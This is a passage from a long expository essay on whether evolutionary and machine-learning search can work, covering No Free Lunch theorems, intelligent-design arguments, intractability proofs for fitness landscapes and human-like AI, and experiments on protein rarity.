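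But someone who doubts evolution can deny that such intermediate forms exist. In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), the biochemist Michael Behe argues that many systems inside cells are like a mousetrap with five parts. A trap missing one part catches no mice at all, so, he argues, selection would not have preserved any of the parts until all five were there. He is in effect claiming that these systems are like Tempus's watches.

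The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström thinks this claim is much weaker than it looks. *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) describes two ways evolution can avoid the problem. A part may first evolve for a different job and take on its present one later. A gene may also be copied by accident, which leaves one copy to do the old job while the other changes. In either case the early versions are useful, though not for the finished system's purpose. Showing that a system stops working when it loses a part therefore doesn't establish whether it had useful predecessors, so biologists have to investigate each system separately.

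### The No Free Lunch theorem

The examples so far suggest that a search needs some structure in the problem that it can use. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general result of this kind, which they called No Free Lunch. All searches that never check the same candidate twice, including blind guessing, perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates.

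A small example shows why. Three boxes, A, B and C, each either contain a prize or are empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. Alice opens the boxes in alphabetical order. Bob also starts with A, but he opens B next if A had a prize and C next if it was empty, because he hopes that prizes lie next to each other. In the four arrangements where A is empty, B has a prize in two and C has a prize in two. The same is true of the four where A has a prize. Bob therefore learns nothing about the other boxes by opening A, and both players find a prize within two tries in six of the eight arrangements.

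Häggström compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down. Turning over other cards gives no clue about which of the remaining cards is the ace, so no order of turning them over is better than another. He considers the theorem correct but banal. Its consequences can still sound strange. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) point out in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that a search that always climbs would on average take as long to find the highest point as one that always descends.

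The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of problems. If the problems in a set are equally likely, it holds if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates in any of its problems gives a problem that is also in the set. The three arrangements with exactly one prize form such a set, because moving the prize to another box gives another of the three, so no strategy has an advantage on them. But suppose we know that there are two prizes in neighbouring boxes, either in A and B or in B and C. Shuffling could put the prizes in A and C, which is not in the set, so the theorem no longer applies. Opening B first is certain to reveal a prize, while opening A first reveals one only half the time.

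Only 15 of the 255 sets that one can make from the eight arrangements are closed under permutation. But nobody picks sets of problems at random, so it would be a mistake to use another counting argument to conclude that real problems are probably not closed under permutation. We have to look at the problems themselves. According to Gyges, the theorem would matter in practice only if the problems people want to solve had nothing in common, and they clearly do have things in common.

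### Dembski's argument from No Free Lunch

William Dembski, whose threshold of 1 in 10^150 came up earlier, used the theorem to argue against evolution in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). As Häggström reconstructs the argument, Dembski starts from the point that a blind search through DNA sequences would never find one that makes a complex animal, and Häggström agrees with this. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 sequences of up to three billion letters, the length of the human genome, and the share that would produce such an animal is extremely small. Dembski then argues from the No Free Lunch theorem that no other search, including mutation and selection, can be expected to do better unless somebody has fitted the search to the fitness landscape or the landscape to the search. Dembski thinks this would require an intelligent designer.

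Häggström replies that the theorem applies only if the fitness landscape looks as though it was drawn at random from all possible landscapes. In such a landscape, we can't infer anything about the fitness of a sequence's neighbours from its own fitness. Changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the entire genome with random letters. But a newborn carries 100 to 200 new mutations, according to an estimate that Wilf and Ewens cite, and most newborns are healthy. Real fitness landscapes therefore have what Häggström calls clustering, which means that similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, and local search depends on this.

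The theorem's average includes the clustered landscapes, but Häggström argues that they make up such a tiny share of the total that they barely affect it. Treating all landscapes as equally likely is a strange way to represent ignorance about which one is real, because it makes it impossible to learn from experience. Häggström imagines that scientists have measured 1,000 pairs of neighbouring sequences, each pair far from the others, and found that the two members of a pair almost always have similar fitness, although different pairs differ a lot. Most people would expect the next pair to match as well. Someone who regarded all landscapes as equally likely would have to say that the 1,000 matching pairs were a coincidence and revealed nothing about the next one.

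Dembski's remaining option is to argue that clustering itself shows that somebody designed the landscape. Häggström finds this silly, because similar causes often have similar effects throughout nature, and many cases have ordinary physical explanations. For example, many mutations in humans make no difference to fitness because they fall in stretches of DNA that don't code for anything. He also sees no reason to expect blind natural forces to produce a landscape without clustering, since uniform distributions over everything imaginable are rarely good models of what the laws of nature do.

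Häggström's reply is convincing against Dembski's use of the theorem, but it does not prove that mutation and selection are enough to produce animals. He says in a footnote that clustering does not guarantee that evolution can climb the high peaks. If most mutations do nothing, a population can survive them, but it still needs some that help.

Häggström also corrects an ally, the biologist H. Allen Orr, who had argued that No Free Lunch doesn't apply to evolution because fitness landscapes change over time. Wolpert and Macready proved a version of the theorem for scores that change over time, so Dembski could have used that version instead. His argument would still have failed for the same reason, because real landscapes don't change into arbitrary ones.

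Dembski later developed the argument under the name "conservation of information". If an ordinary search succeeds only because it suits its landscape, he argues, then something had to find that search among all the possible ones, and finding it is at least as hard as the original problem. The argument draws on correct mathematics. Suppose the available searches succeed with an average probability of p, the same as blind guessing. Then at most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more, since otherwise those searches alone would push the average above p. For example, if blind guessing has a 1 in a million chance, at most 1 in 500,000 searches can have a chance of 1/2 or better.

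This shows that choosing a search at random from such a collection gains nothing. But to apply it to evolution, Dembski would have to show that the combination of search and landscape arose in nature in a similar way. Mutation changes DNA a little at a time because of how cells copy it, and similar molecules behave similarly because the same physical forces act on both. Neither fact looks like the result of a random choice among all conceivable searches. Häggström dismisses a 2005 paper by Dembski on this theme as irrelevant mathematics.

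Others have used No Free Lunch against artificial intelligence. In *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020), published by Mind Matters, an outlet sympathetic to intelligent design, the programmer Jonathan Bartlett discusses a program that evolved 100 random combinations of mathematical operations into learning methods, including simple neural networks. He isn't surprised that it could solve some problems, but he thinks expecting it to extend to larger and broader ones shows a deep misunderstanding, because no search is good in every space. That premise is true, but it would be enough for a program to do well on the problems people actually have, and we can't tell from No Free Lunch how broad a range of those a single method can handle.

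### Giving simple problems more weight

If it is unreasonable to treat all problems as equally likely, one alternative is to treat simple problems as more likely. Everitt and colleagues do this with the universal distribution, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. They measure a problem's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that can produce all its scores, and they halve the problem's weight for every extra bit. A problem that takes 100 bits therefore gets about a million times as much weight as one that takes 120. Feeding coin flips into a computer as a program and seeing which problem it outputs gives nearly the same weights.

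They justify this by assuming that an unknown computer program generates the problem and that, without further knowledge, all programs should be treated equally. Almost all problems in a large space are close to random and have no description much shorter than a list of their scores. Treating all problems as equally likely therefore means expecting randomness nearly every time. The universal distribution instead gives more probability to problems with a pattern, without specifying which pattern. For example, if a hundred scores follow a simple curve, it is reasonable under this distribution to expect the next one to follow it too.

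Everitt and colleagues prove that a free lunch exists under this distribution, meaning that some searches do better than others on average. Lattimore and Hutter had argued in 2011 that a similar preference for simplicity helps with learning from examples. But Everitt and colleagues also prove, under weak assumptions, that no search a computer could run does much better than random guessing on average.

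This surprising result comes from problems in which one candidate is good and all the others are equally bad, such as Arthur's lock if it never clicks. In a space of 2^n candidates, a program can describe such a problem using n bits for the position of the good candidate and a fixed number of bits, c, for the instruction to make all the others bad. Each of these problems therefore gets a weight of at least about 2^−(n+c). There are 2^n of them, so together they get at least about 2^−c, however large the space is. No method can search them efficiently, so they alone make the average search time grow in proportion to the size of the space.

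But an average like this can be misleading, because a few very hard problems can dominate it. Suppose one problem in a thousand is a silent lock with a trillion settings, and the other 999 take 100 tries each. The average is then about 500 million tries, even though almost all the problems are easy. Everitt and colleagues' result shows that simplicity alone doesn't make a problem easy to search, but local search could still work well on most of the problems people care about.

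### Whether the structure needs an explanation

If local search works only on suitable landscapes, why does biology have them? In *The Compatibility of Evolution and Design* (2021), the theologian E. V. R. Kojonen accepts that evolution happened but argues that it has very demanding preconditions. He says viable organisms must lie close together in the space of possible organisms and form a network through which evolution can travel. He compares these preconditions to the fine-tuning of the constants of physics, and concludes that explaining life by evolution leaves room for design, or even supports it.

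Some computer scientists argue that crediting evolution for an organ leaves out most of the explanation, just as crediting a computer for solving a problem leaves out the programmer's work. Their evidence comes from evolutionary algorithms, programs that solve problems by mutation and selection, which people have written for about half a century. Early enthusiasts hoped that one such program would work well on almost anything. In practice, programmers have to choose the population size, the mutation rate, and how to select and combine parents, and a program with badly chosen settings often fails. Even a well-designed program may get stuck if the fitness landscape has many low peaks.

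This argument is better than Dembski's because it starts from the premise that evolution successfully searched a very large space. With that premise, it can't support the counting argument. It is also unclear how surprising the structure should be. The computer scientists are right that evolution would be hopeless with most mathematically possible fitness functions, but a living thing's fitness depends on physics and chemistry. If two proteins of 300 amino acids differ in only one, the other 299 attract and repel one another in much the same way in both. Somebody who knew this but had never heard of evolution would expect such proteins to behave similarly more often than not.

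The comparison with programmers is also imperfect. Programmers choose the mutation rate by hand, but an organism's own genes affect how accurately its cells copy DNA, so mutation rates are partly heritable and selection can change them. This doesn't explain how the first organisms came to have a workable rate, or why physical laws make similar things behave similarly. Kojonen can fairly ask about both, and the second is essentially Willard's question about where order comes from.

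Experience with evolutionary algorithms matters more for predicting whether new searches will succeed. Programmers who supply variation, selection and a lot of time often get stuck, and they may have to change the representation of the problem, the scoring or the search itself before they make any progress. The evolution of eyes is therefore not a good reason to expect the same method to work on almost any engineering problem.

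## Proofs that some searches are intractable, and whether they apply

Some problems that stall an evolutionary algorithm would probably stall any other algorithm too. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if, under standard assumptions, no method can solve every instance of it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. Researchers have used intractability proofs to argue that populations may never reach the peaks of their fitness landscapes, that evolution could not reliably have produced a fast-thinking mind, and that engineers cannot build a human-like mind by training a machine on human behaviour.

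### A colouring puzzle as hard as a timetable

*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the usual method of proof with a child and a parent. The child has three crayons and has to colour a map so that no two neighbouring areas have the same colour. The parent has to fit meetings, shopping and dental appointments around deadlines and other people's plans. Suppose the parent finds easy ways to turn any scheduling problem into a map and a correctly coloured map back into a schedule. For example, each area might stand for an appointment and each colour for a time of day, with two areas sharing a border if the same person must attend both appointments. (A full translation needs extra areas, because some patterns of clashes don't fit on a flat map.) The parent could then give every scheduling problem to the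 child as a map to colour.

Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. A method that solved every colouring problem quickly would also solve every scheduling problem quickly, so colouring is at least as hard as scheduling. Both problems are NP-hard, which means a fast method for either would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method or proved it impossible, but most computer scientists think there is none.

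This kind of hardness concerns the worst case. A map with 50 areas has 3^50 possible colourings, or about 7 × 10^23, but if the areas lie in a row, the child can finish in a minute by alternating two crayons. The proof implies only that any fast method will fail on some maps. It doesn't show how common those maps are, or whether the child will ever meet one. Anyone who applies such a proof to nature or a machine therefore has to show that the problem it faces is one of the hard ones.

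### Climbs that take too long

Biologists who study fitness landscapes have mostly worried that populations get stuck on low peaks. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) asked whether a population can be expected to reach even a low peak in a reasonable time.

A climb can be long even when the peak is close to the start. Suppose that fitness depends on three genes with two versions each, written 0 and 1, and that it rises in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each genotype differs from the next by one mutation, so a population that starts at 000 can take seven steps to reach the peak at 100, which is only one mutation away. Each extra gene doubles the length of the list, so with 30 genes the climb can take over a billion steps. The mathematicians Klee and Minty doubled a long climb with each new variable in this way, and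 *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) describes their construction as the model for many later ones.

In the example with three genes, a population that moves to a random fitter neighbour each time needs only about three steps on average, so it would have to be unlucky to take the long route. But the mathematicians Matoušek and Szabó proved that random choice doesn't always help, and Kaznatcheev translated their theorem into biological terms. Their landscapes have a single peak and no pairs of mutations that are harmful separately but beneficial together, so they lack the lock-and-key traps that can stop a local search altogether. With n genes, a population could reach the peak from any genotype in at most n steps by changing each wrong gene once. Yet a population that starts at a random genotype and always takes a random beneficial mutation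 will almost certainly need at least e^(c × n^(1/3)) steps, where c is some positive constant.

This number eventually grows faster than any power of n. The theorem doesn't specify c, but if c were 1, reaching the peak would take at least 22,000 steps with 1,000 genes and about 10^43 with a million. The population misses the short path because selection only favours mutations that are beneficial now, and some of these have to be reversed later. In the small example, the population moves from 000 to 001 and eventually has to change its third gene back to 0.

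In other landscapes, no short path exists. Kaznatcheev uses the NK model, a standard model of epistasis in which each of n genes contributes to fitness by an amount that depends on its own version and those of K other genes. If K is 0, every mutation has a fixed effect and any climb takes at most n steps. If K is 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every upward path takes at least 2^(cn) steps, again for some positive c.

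Kaznatcheev proves this by reduction from a problem in which one sets variables to true or false to satisfy conditions such as "A is true or B is false". Each condition has a weight, and the aim is to reach a point where changing any single variable can't increase the total weight of the satisfied conditions. Kaznatcheev assigns a gene to each variable and each condition. A condition's gene adds the condition's weight to fitness if the two variables satisfy it, plus a bonus of 1 if the gene is in version 1. Its contribution therefore depends on two other genes, so K is 2. Once all the condition genes are in version 1, every upward path through the landscape matches an upward path in the original problem, and computer scientists had already shown that some of those paths are exponentially long.

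This result needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only processes that move uphill one mutation at a time. Kaznatcheev also proved a broader result, which assumes that some local search problems have no fast solution by any method, as most computer scientists believe. Under that assumption, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on every landscape with K = 2, even with sexual reproduction, random drift or mechanisms that biologists have yet to discover.

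Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, looked for landscapes on which climbs are always short. A diagram of the gene interactions has a dot for each gene and a line between any two genes whose effects depend on each other. If each gene has two versions, genes interact only in pairs, and the lines form a tree, with no closed loops, the length of any climb grows at most with the square of the number of genes. But exponentially long climbs are possible with three versions of each gene, even if the lines form a simple chain, and with two versions if the diagram has fairly simple loops.

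A search may miss a climb that is possible, so researchers have also asked when sensible searches go wrong. They measure how far a diagram departs from a chain by its pathwidth, which is 1 for a chain. According to *Local search for valued constraint satisfaction parameterized by treedepth* (Kaznatcheev, 2024), a search that always takes the steepest step can need exponentially many steps at pathwidth 7. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) concerns landscapes where every route from a bad starting point is exponentially long.

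Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, recount an example from another of Kaznatcheev's papers. On a landscape with only 120 genes, a population would need longer than the time since the Big Bang to reach the peak, even if a new beneficial mutation spread through it every second. But Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from this work. Nobody knows whether real populations face such landscapes or how common they are, and the models grossly simplify evolution. Measuring every genotype can't settle the question, because 120 genes with two versions each already have about 10^36 combinations.

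Even if such landscapes are common, a population gets fitter at every step of a long climb, so the search hasn't failed just because the climb is long. Kaznatcheev concludes that biologists should expect organisms to have room for improvement instead of assuming that they are at peaks. He mentions laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that were still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in an unchanging environment, although he admits that they might have been moving from one easily reached peak to another.

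His results are therefore evidence against the idea that evolution optimises organisms, and much weaker evidence against the idea that it finds things that work. They also show a gap in the usual reply to counting arguments. Maynard Smith's word game requires a working protein to have usable neighbours. On these landscapes every genotype below a peak has a fitter neighbour, so a search can keep moving, but that doesn't guarantee it will reach a particular genotype in the time available.

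### Simple rules that selection cannot find

*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's model of evolution as a form of learning. In the model, an organism follows a rule that gives one of two responses in each set of circumstances. A cell, for instance, might switch a gene on or off depending on which chemicals are present. One response is ideal in each case, and the organism's fitness depends on how often it gives that response. Mutation can be any fast random procedure that turns one rule into another. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if some such procedure, combined with selection, gets close to the ideal rule, whichever rule in the class that is, using only polynomial numbers of generations and mutants.

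Some useful classes of rules are evolvable. Suppose there are three chemicals, all eight combinations are equally common, and the ideal rule is to respond when chemicals 1 and 3 are both present. A cell that always responds is right 25% of the time. A mutation that makes it respond only when chemical 1 is present raises this to 75%, and a second mutation that makes it also require chemical 3 raises it to 100%. Valiant proved that rules of this form are evolvable when every combination is equally common.

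Now suppose that the cell should respond when exactly one of chemicals 1 and 3 is present. This is a parity rule, because it depends on whether the number of those chemicals present is odd or even. A cell that tracks chemicals 1 and 2 instead, or chemical 1 alone, gives the right response in four of the eight cases, which is no better than chance. Every parity rule except the correct one scores exactly 50%. With 100 chemicals, a rule that is wrong about one of them scores the same as a rule that is wrong about all of them, so selection can't favor the rule that is closer to correct.

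This does not yet prove that parity is out of reach, because mutation might produce something cleverer than parity rules. The proof uses Vitaly Feldman's result that a class of rules is evolvable if and only if a learner can learn it efficiently from correlational statistical queries. In each query, the learner asks about an unknown rule f, whose responses are written as +1 and −1. It chooses a function φ with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ(x) × f(x) over all circumstances x, with an error of at most a tolerance τ. It never sees f's response to any single case. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states the two directions of Feldman's equivalence as separate theorems.

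A learner that uses these queries can imitate evolution, because a mutant's fitness is itself an average of this kind. If φ is the mutant's own rule, φ(x) × f(x) is +1 where the mutant gives the ideal response and −1 where it doesn't. Feldman's more surprising result is the converse, that evolution can imitate any learner that uses these queries. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) notes that this requires fitness to treat each response as simply right or wrong. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal rules that gradually change.

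Parity is hard for any learner of this kind because each query may rule out very few of the 2^n parity rules for n chemicals. When all combinations of chemicals are equally common, the squares of φ's correlations with these rules add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² rules can have a correlation of τ or more with φ. For the rest, an answer of zero is within the permitted error, so the learner may learn only that the true rule is not one of those 1/τ². With 100 chemicals and a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of about 10^30 rules, so the learner needs around 10^24 queries.

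The search is hard because an average score reveals so little about the rule. A learner that sees individual cases doesn't have this problem. Suppose the cell should respond to chemicals 1 and 2 together, and to 2 and 3 together, but not to all three. From the first case, the parity rule tracks exactly one of chemicals 1 and 2. Adding chemical 3 to that pair changes the response, so the rule also tracks chemical 3. Since the cell should respond to 2 and 3 together, the rule can't track chemical 2, so it must track chemical 1. For 100 chemicals, a computer can find the rule in the same way from slightly more than 100 random cases. A search can therefore fail in a very large space even when the answer is simple and another method would find it almost at once.

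Parity also becomes easier if the chemicals are usually absent or if only a few of them are relevant. If each of the 100 chemicals is present only 1% of the time, independently of the others, a parity rule that is wrong about 50 chemicals gives the right response 68% of the time. One that is wrong about ten is right 91% of the time, and one that is wrong about a single chemical is right 99% of the time. Selection can therefore favor rules with fewer errors. If only three chemicals are relevant, there are 161,700 ways to choose them from the 100, so even trying every parity rule of that size is feasible.

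Nobody has shown that organisms depend on the large parity rules that this proof excludes. Kaznatcheev wrote in 2013 that only computer scientists had taken up Valiant's model, partly because it isn't written in biologists' language. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) notes that few studies have tested the model's predictions, even in simulations. The proof therefore supports the claim that selection has limits more strongly than it supports any claim about where organisms reach them.

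### How far the same limit applies to gradient descent

Gradient descent calculates slopes, which seems to give it an advantage over selection. But if the loss is an average over all cases, the slope contains little more information about the unknown rule than Valiant's fitness score does. Let g(x) be the network's output for case x and g′(x) the rate at which this output changes as one parameter w increases. With the squared error as the loss, the slope for w is

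2 × average of g(x)g′(x) − 2 × average of f(x)g′(x).

The unknown rule f appears only in the second average. Apart from a change of scale, that average is a correlational statistical query with g′ in place of φ. If noise or rounding blurs the slope by more than τ on that scale, the program can't distinguish the slopes produced by all but about 1/τ² of the parity rules. Like selection, a program with this much blur can't efficiently learn large parity rules when all combinations of inputs are equally common, whatever network it trains.

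Unlike the setting of the proof, real training usually computes slopes from small batches of examples, with high numerical precision. If a batch contains one example, the slope is 2 × (g(x) − f(x)) × g′(x), and the program can work out f(x) from it unless g′(x) is zero. The proof limits gradient descent only to the extent that averaging and noise hide individual examples, so it doesn't apply in this case. Only a suitable network could use this information, and experiments that train ordinary networks on parity can test whether they do.

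### Whether evolution could have designed a fast mind

Cognitive scientists face a version of this problem. On the classical account of rationality, a person considers the possible actions and chooses the one with the highest expected value. This is intractable in general, so the account doesn't explain how people decide in time. Rich and colleagues examine three theories meant to avoid the difficulty. On the adaptive toolbox theory, people use simple rules of thumb that ignore most of the information. On the massive modularity theory, the mind has many specialised parts that each use only a little information. On the resource-rationality theory, people make the best decisions they can, given the time and effort that thinking takes. All three theories depend on evolution having produced a mind that works quickly, which Rich and colleagues call "tractable-by-design".

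Rich and colleagues ask how hard it would be for evolution to produce a mind adapted to its environment. They describe the environment by listing the situations an organism may encounter, how it perceives each one, and how good each possible action would be. Evolution has to find a mind of the permitted type that acts well enough on average and doesn't need too many resources to run. A toolbox mind, for example, may look at only a few of the available cues. Evolution can add cues one at a time if each is useful by itself, but the definition of the problem doesn't guarantee that they are.

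Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is intractable for each of the three types of mind. The proofs are reductions from a problem called Exact Cover by 3-Sets. For example, suppose 30 guests need taxis home and you have a list of trios willing to share. The problem is to choose ten trios so that every guest travels exactly once. No known method does this quickly for every possible list. Rich and colleagues translate any such list into an environment in which finding a good enough mind would solve the taxi problem. Asking only for decent decisions instead of perfect ones doesn't make the problem tractable.

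They also prove that a classically rational mind is easy to evolve. Evolution would only need to supply a short program that works through every combination of actions and situations and picks the best action, and the program's length doesn't depend on the environment. A mind running this program would take an astronomical time to make each decision, so it is hardly a practical alternative. But the result supports their main point, that the three theories make thinking easy by leaving the hard work to evolution.

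Rich and colleagues answer the objection that evolution is random and has no goal by saying that they assume neither determinism nor foresight. This is a good answer to the point about randomness, because under standard assumptions, adding randomness to a search doesn't let it solve intractable problems efficiently.

The argument is less effective against the point that evolution did not have to succeed in every environment. The theorems imply that no fast process finds a good enough mind in every environment where one exists. Our ancestors lived in a limited range of environments, and nothing required them to reach a standard fixed in advance. Species that did badly died out or lived somewhere else. The proofs are therefore compatible with evolution having produced fast, effective minds.

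Rich and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They object to explanations that stop at "evolution did it" without saying what made the actual environments easier than the worst ones. They suggest that the world must be somehow "friendly", perhaps to both minds and evolution, in that it tends to present solvable problems, but they admit that this is not yet an explanation. Their suggestion is similar to Häggström's claim that real fitness landscapes are clustered, but has less evidence behind it. Rich and colleagues would bet that evolution did only part of the adapting, and that it produced minds able to adjust how they make decisions.

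### The theorem against human-like AI

Rich and some of the same colleagues later used this type of proof to support a much more controversial claim. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they formally prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future can be "at best decoys".

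The Ingenia theorem concerns an imagined engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions and can draw examples of human behaviour from a source. Each example consists of a situation and what a person did in it. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If a person might take two of the ten possible actions in a situation, a random choice would be human-like 20% of the time, so a program that managed 21% would be good enough. The theorem states that no fast method can reliably find such a program.

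The theorem's proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast way to learn human behaviour would also solve a problem that other researchers had already shown to be intractable. In that problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, one sees strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, one could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, run the method, and test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat chance, the labels would be predictable. The proof does not rely on counting situations, although human behaviour does cover an astronomical number of them. A 900-word conversation with just two sensible choices for each word can go in more than 10^270 ways.

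The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that this last step is a mistake, because a method that learns from human behaviour might not work on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof needs a method that can learn from any source of examples that a fast program could generate, whereas human behaviour is a particular source with a great deal of structure. People who play chess, for example, mostly follow the rules, so a learner can exclude most conceivable moves in advance. The theorem holds if "AI-by-Learning" means learning from an arbitrary source, but then it amounts to the familiar result that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues have not proved it for learning from human behaviour.

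Guerzhoy supports this by applying the proof to a different task. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour, so one could replace the situations with photographs and the behaviour with their categories, and "prove" that no machine can learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Machines learned to do so years ago. Guerzhoy also observes that the same proof would cover the trivial task of telling bright images from dark ones, which counts against the objection that the engineers succeeded at an intractable task by luck.

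His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Map colouring is NP-hard, but that doesn't make the earlier example, a map with its areas in a row, hard to colour. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues have shown that some sources of examples are hard to learn from, but not that people are one of them. They present their idealised conditions as making Dr Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but this doesn't answer the objection, because replacing human behaviour with an arbitrary source may make the task harder.

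Guerzhoy considers a possible repair to the proof, based on the suggestion that people can carry out almost any procedure, including ones whose results are practically impossible to learn from examples, such as encrypting a message. But people have small working memories and do such things on paper, and learning may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the learner will fail simply because it lacks that information. Anyone who repaired the proof this way would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters.

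A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well. No Free Lunch doesn't rule out a learner whose bias suits a particular problem. Guerzhoy's example is convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images and which achieved the early success on ImageNet. Van Rooij seems to have left room for this. A report on a talk she gave (Neerlandistiek, 2024) describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network.

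Children also pose a problem for a broad reading of the theorem. They learn a good deal of human behaviour by observing other people, and van Rooij and colleagues treat cognition as a form of computation. If no computation could learn human behaviour from examples in a reasonable time, children should fail too. They may well succeed because evolution has given them suitable biases, and because they can act and ask questions as well as observe. But then the difficulty depends on what the learner starts with. Nobody has proved that engineers can't give a machine good enough biases, though Guerzhoy notes that nobody has proved they can either.

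*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*, June 2026) restates the claim in stronger words. It relies on the 2024 theorem to predict that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. This prediction about real machines follows from the theorem only if the theorem covers real human behaviour, and Guerzhoy rejects that step.

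AI systems' benchmark scores from 2026 are only indirect evidence on this question. A benchmark contains tasks of limited size, whereas the theorem concerns how the computation needed for learning grows as situations become more complex. A method whose computation grows exponentially can still do well at the sizes people have tested. Most benchmarks also score systems on correct answers, which a system can give without behaving like a person, so a supporter of the theorem can call even a perfect scorer a decoy.

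Benchmarks could still provide evidence about whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than chance. If systems trained on human behaviour predict what people do in new situations far better than that, and still need only a manageable amount of computation as the situations grow longer and more varied, it becomes hard to believe that people resemble the worst sources in the proof. Useful tests would therefore compare the systems' predictions with people's actual responses and measure how the computation needed for training grows with the complexity of the situations.

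## Experiments on what makes evolutionary search work

Intractability proofs concern the hardest fitness landscapes a population could face, but experiments can show what some real landscapes are like. Biologists have looked for working proteins among trillions of random ones and measured the fitness of nearly every version of a short stretch of a gene. They have also bred computer programs in artificial worlds and changed what selection rewarded to see whether evolution still succeeded.

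### How rare working proteins are

Gelernter's case against Darwin relied on Axe's estimate that about 1 protein in 10^77 works. The best-known experiment on random proteins gave a figure about 65 orders of magnitude higher. In 2001, the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made random chains of 80 amino acids and looked for any that stuck to ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. According to *The Legend of ATP*, they found four families of ATP-binding proteins among 6 × 10^12 random sequences, or about one per 1.5 trillion. The true share is higher if some binders were lost during the experiment, which may have happened.

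Other simple tasks are easier still. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* cites a 2019 experiment in which about 1 in 10^8 random chains of 50 amino acids lodged in a bacterium's membrane and blocked the uptake of an antibiotic. *Selection of a de novo gene that can promote survival* reports that a search through about 10^8 random genes in living *E. coli* found one that helps the bacteria survive a toxin.

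Axe studied a much harder task, breaking down penicillin and similar drugs, which requires an enzyme with many amino acids in the right places. He started with a barely working version of an enzyme that protects bacteria this way. He replaced ten amino acids at a time with random ones that had a similar tendency to attract or repel water, and checked whether the bacteria kept any resistance. He tested four such groups and extrapolated to a whole section of the enzyme, about 150 amino acids long. He concluded that about 1 in 10^64 sequences with the right water-repelling pattern would work. After allowing for other patterns and shapes, he estimated that the share of all sequences that perform such a function might be as low as 1 in 10^77.

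An extrapolation like this magnifies small errors. If 15 groups of ten each keep working about once in 18,000 tries, the chance that all of them do is 1 in 10^64. If the true figure were 1 in 1,800, the chance would be 1 in 10^49. A protein that barely works may also tolerate fewer changes than a sturdy one.

Keefe and Szostak therefore counted successes directly but at an easy task, while Axe chose a difficult task and had to extrapolate. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* recommends random libraries only for undemanding functions, and points out that no such library has produced a protein with the precision of a true enzyme. But the libraries in *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* had at most about 10^13 sequences. Failing to find an enzyme in a library of that size suggests that enzymes are rarer than about 1 in 10^13, which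 is compatible with Axe's estimate but also with enzymes being far more common than he estimated.

The easy tasks matter most for the origin of the first proteins, which had no working neighbours to start from. If 1 random protein in 10^12 can bind ATP, Gelernter's 10^40 tries would have produced about 10^28 binders. Neither estimate shows whether a crude binder can turn into an enzyme by small steps. By Maynard Smith's condition, that depends on whether working proteins have working neighbours.

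### A gene with 514 peaks

Wright worried that populations would get stuck on low peaks, in a passage quoted in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023). Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues tested this in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023) using *folA*, an *E. coli* gene that encodes an enzyme the bacterium needs for growth. The antibiotic trimethoprim works by blocking that enzyme. They chose three adjacent amino acids where mutations often cause resistance. Nine DNA letters code for them, so there are 4^9 = 262,144 possible versions.

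Papkou and colleagues edited nearly all of these versions into bacteria. A spare gene for a similar enzyme kept cells alive if their version of *folA* was broken. The researchers then switched the spare gene off, grew the mixture in a dose of trimethoprim, and sequenced the DNA before and after to see which versions had become more common. This gave fitness values for 99.7% of the versions.

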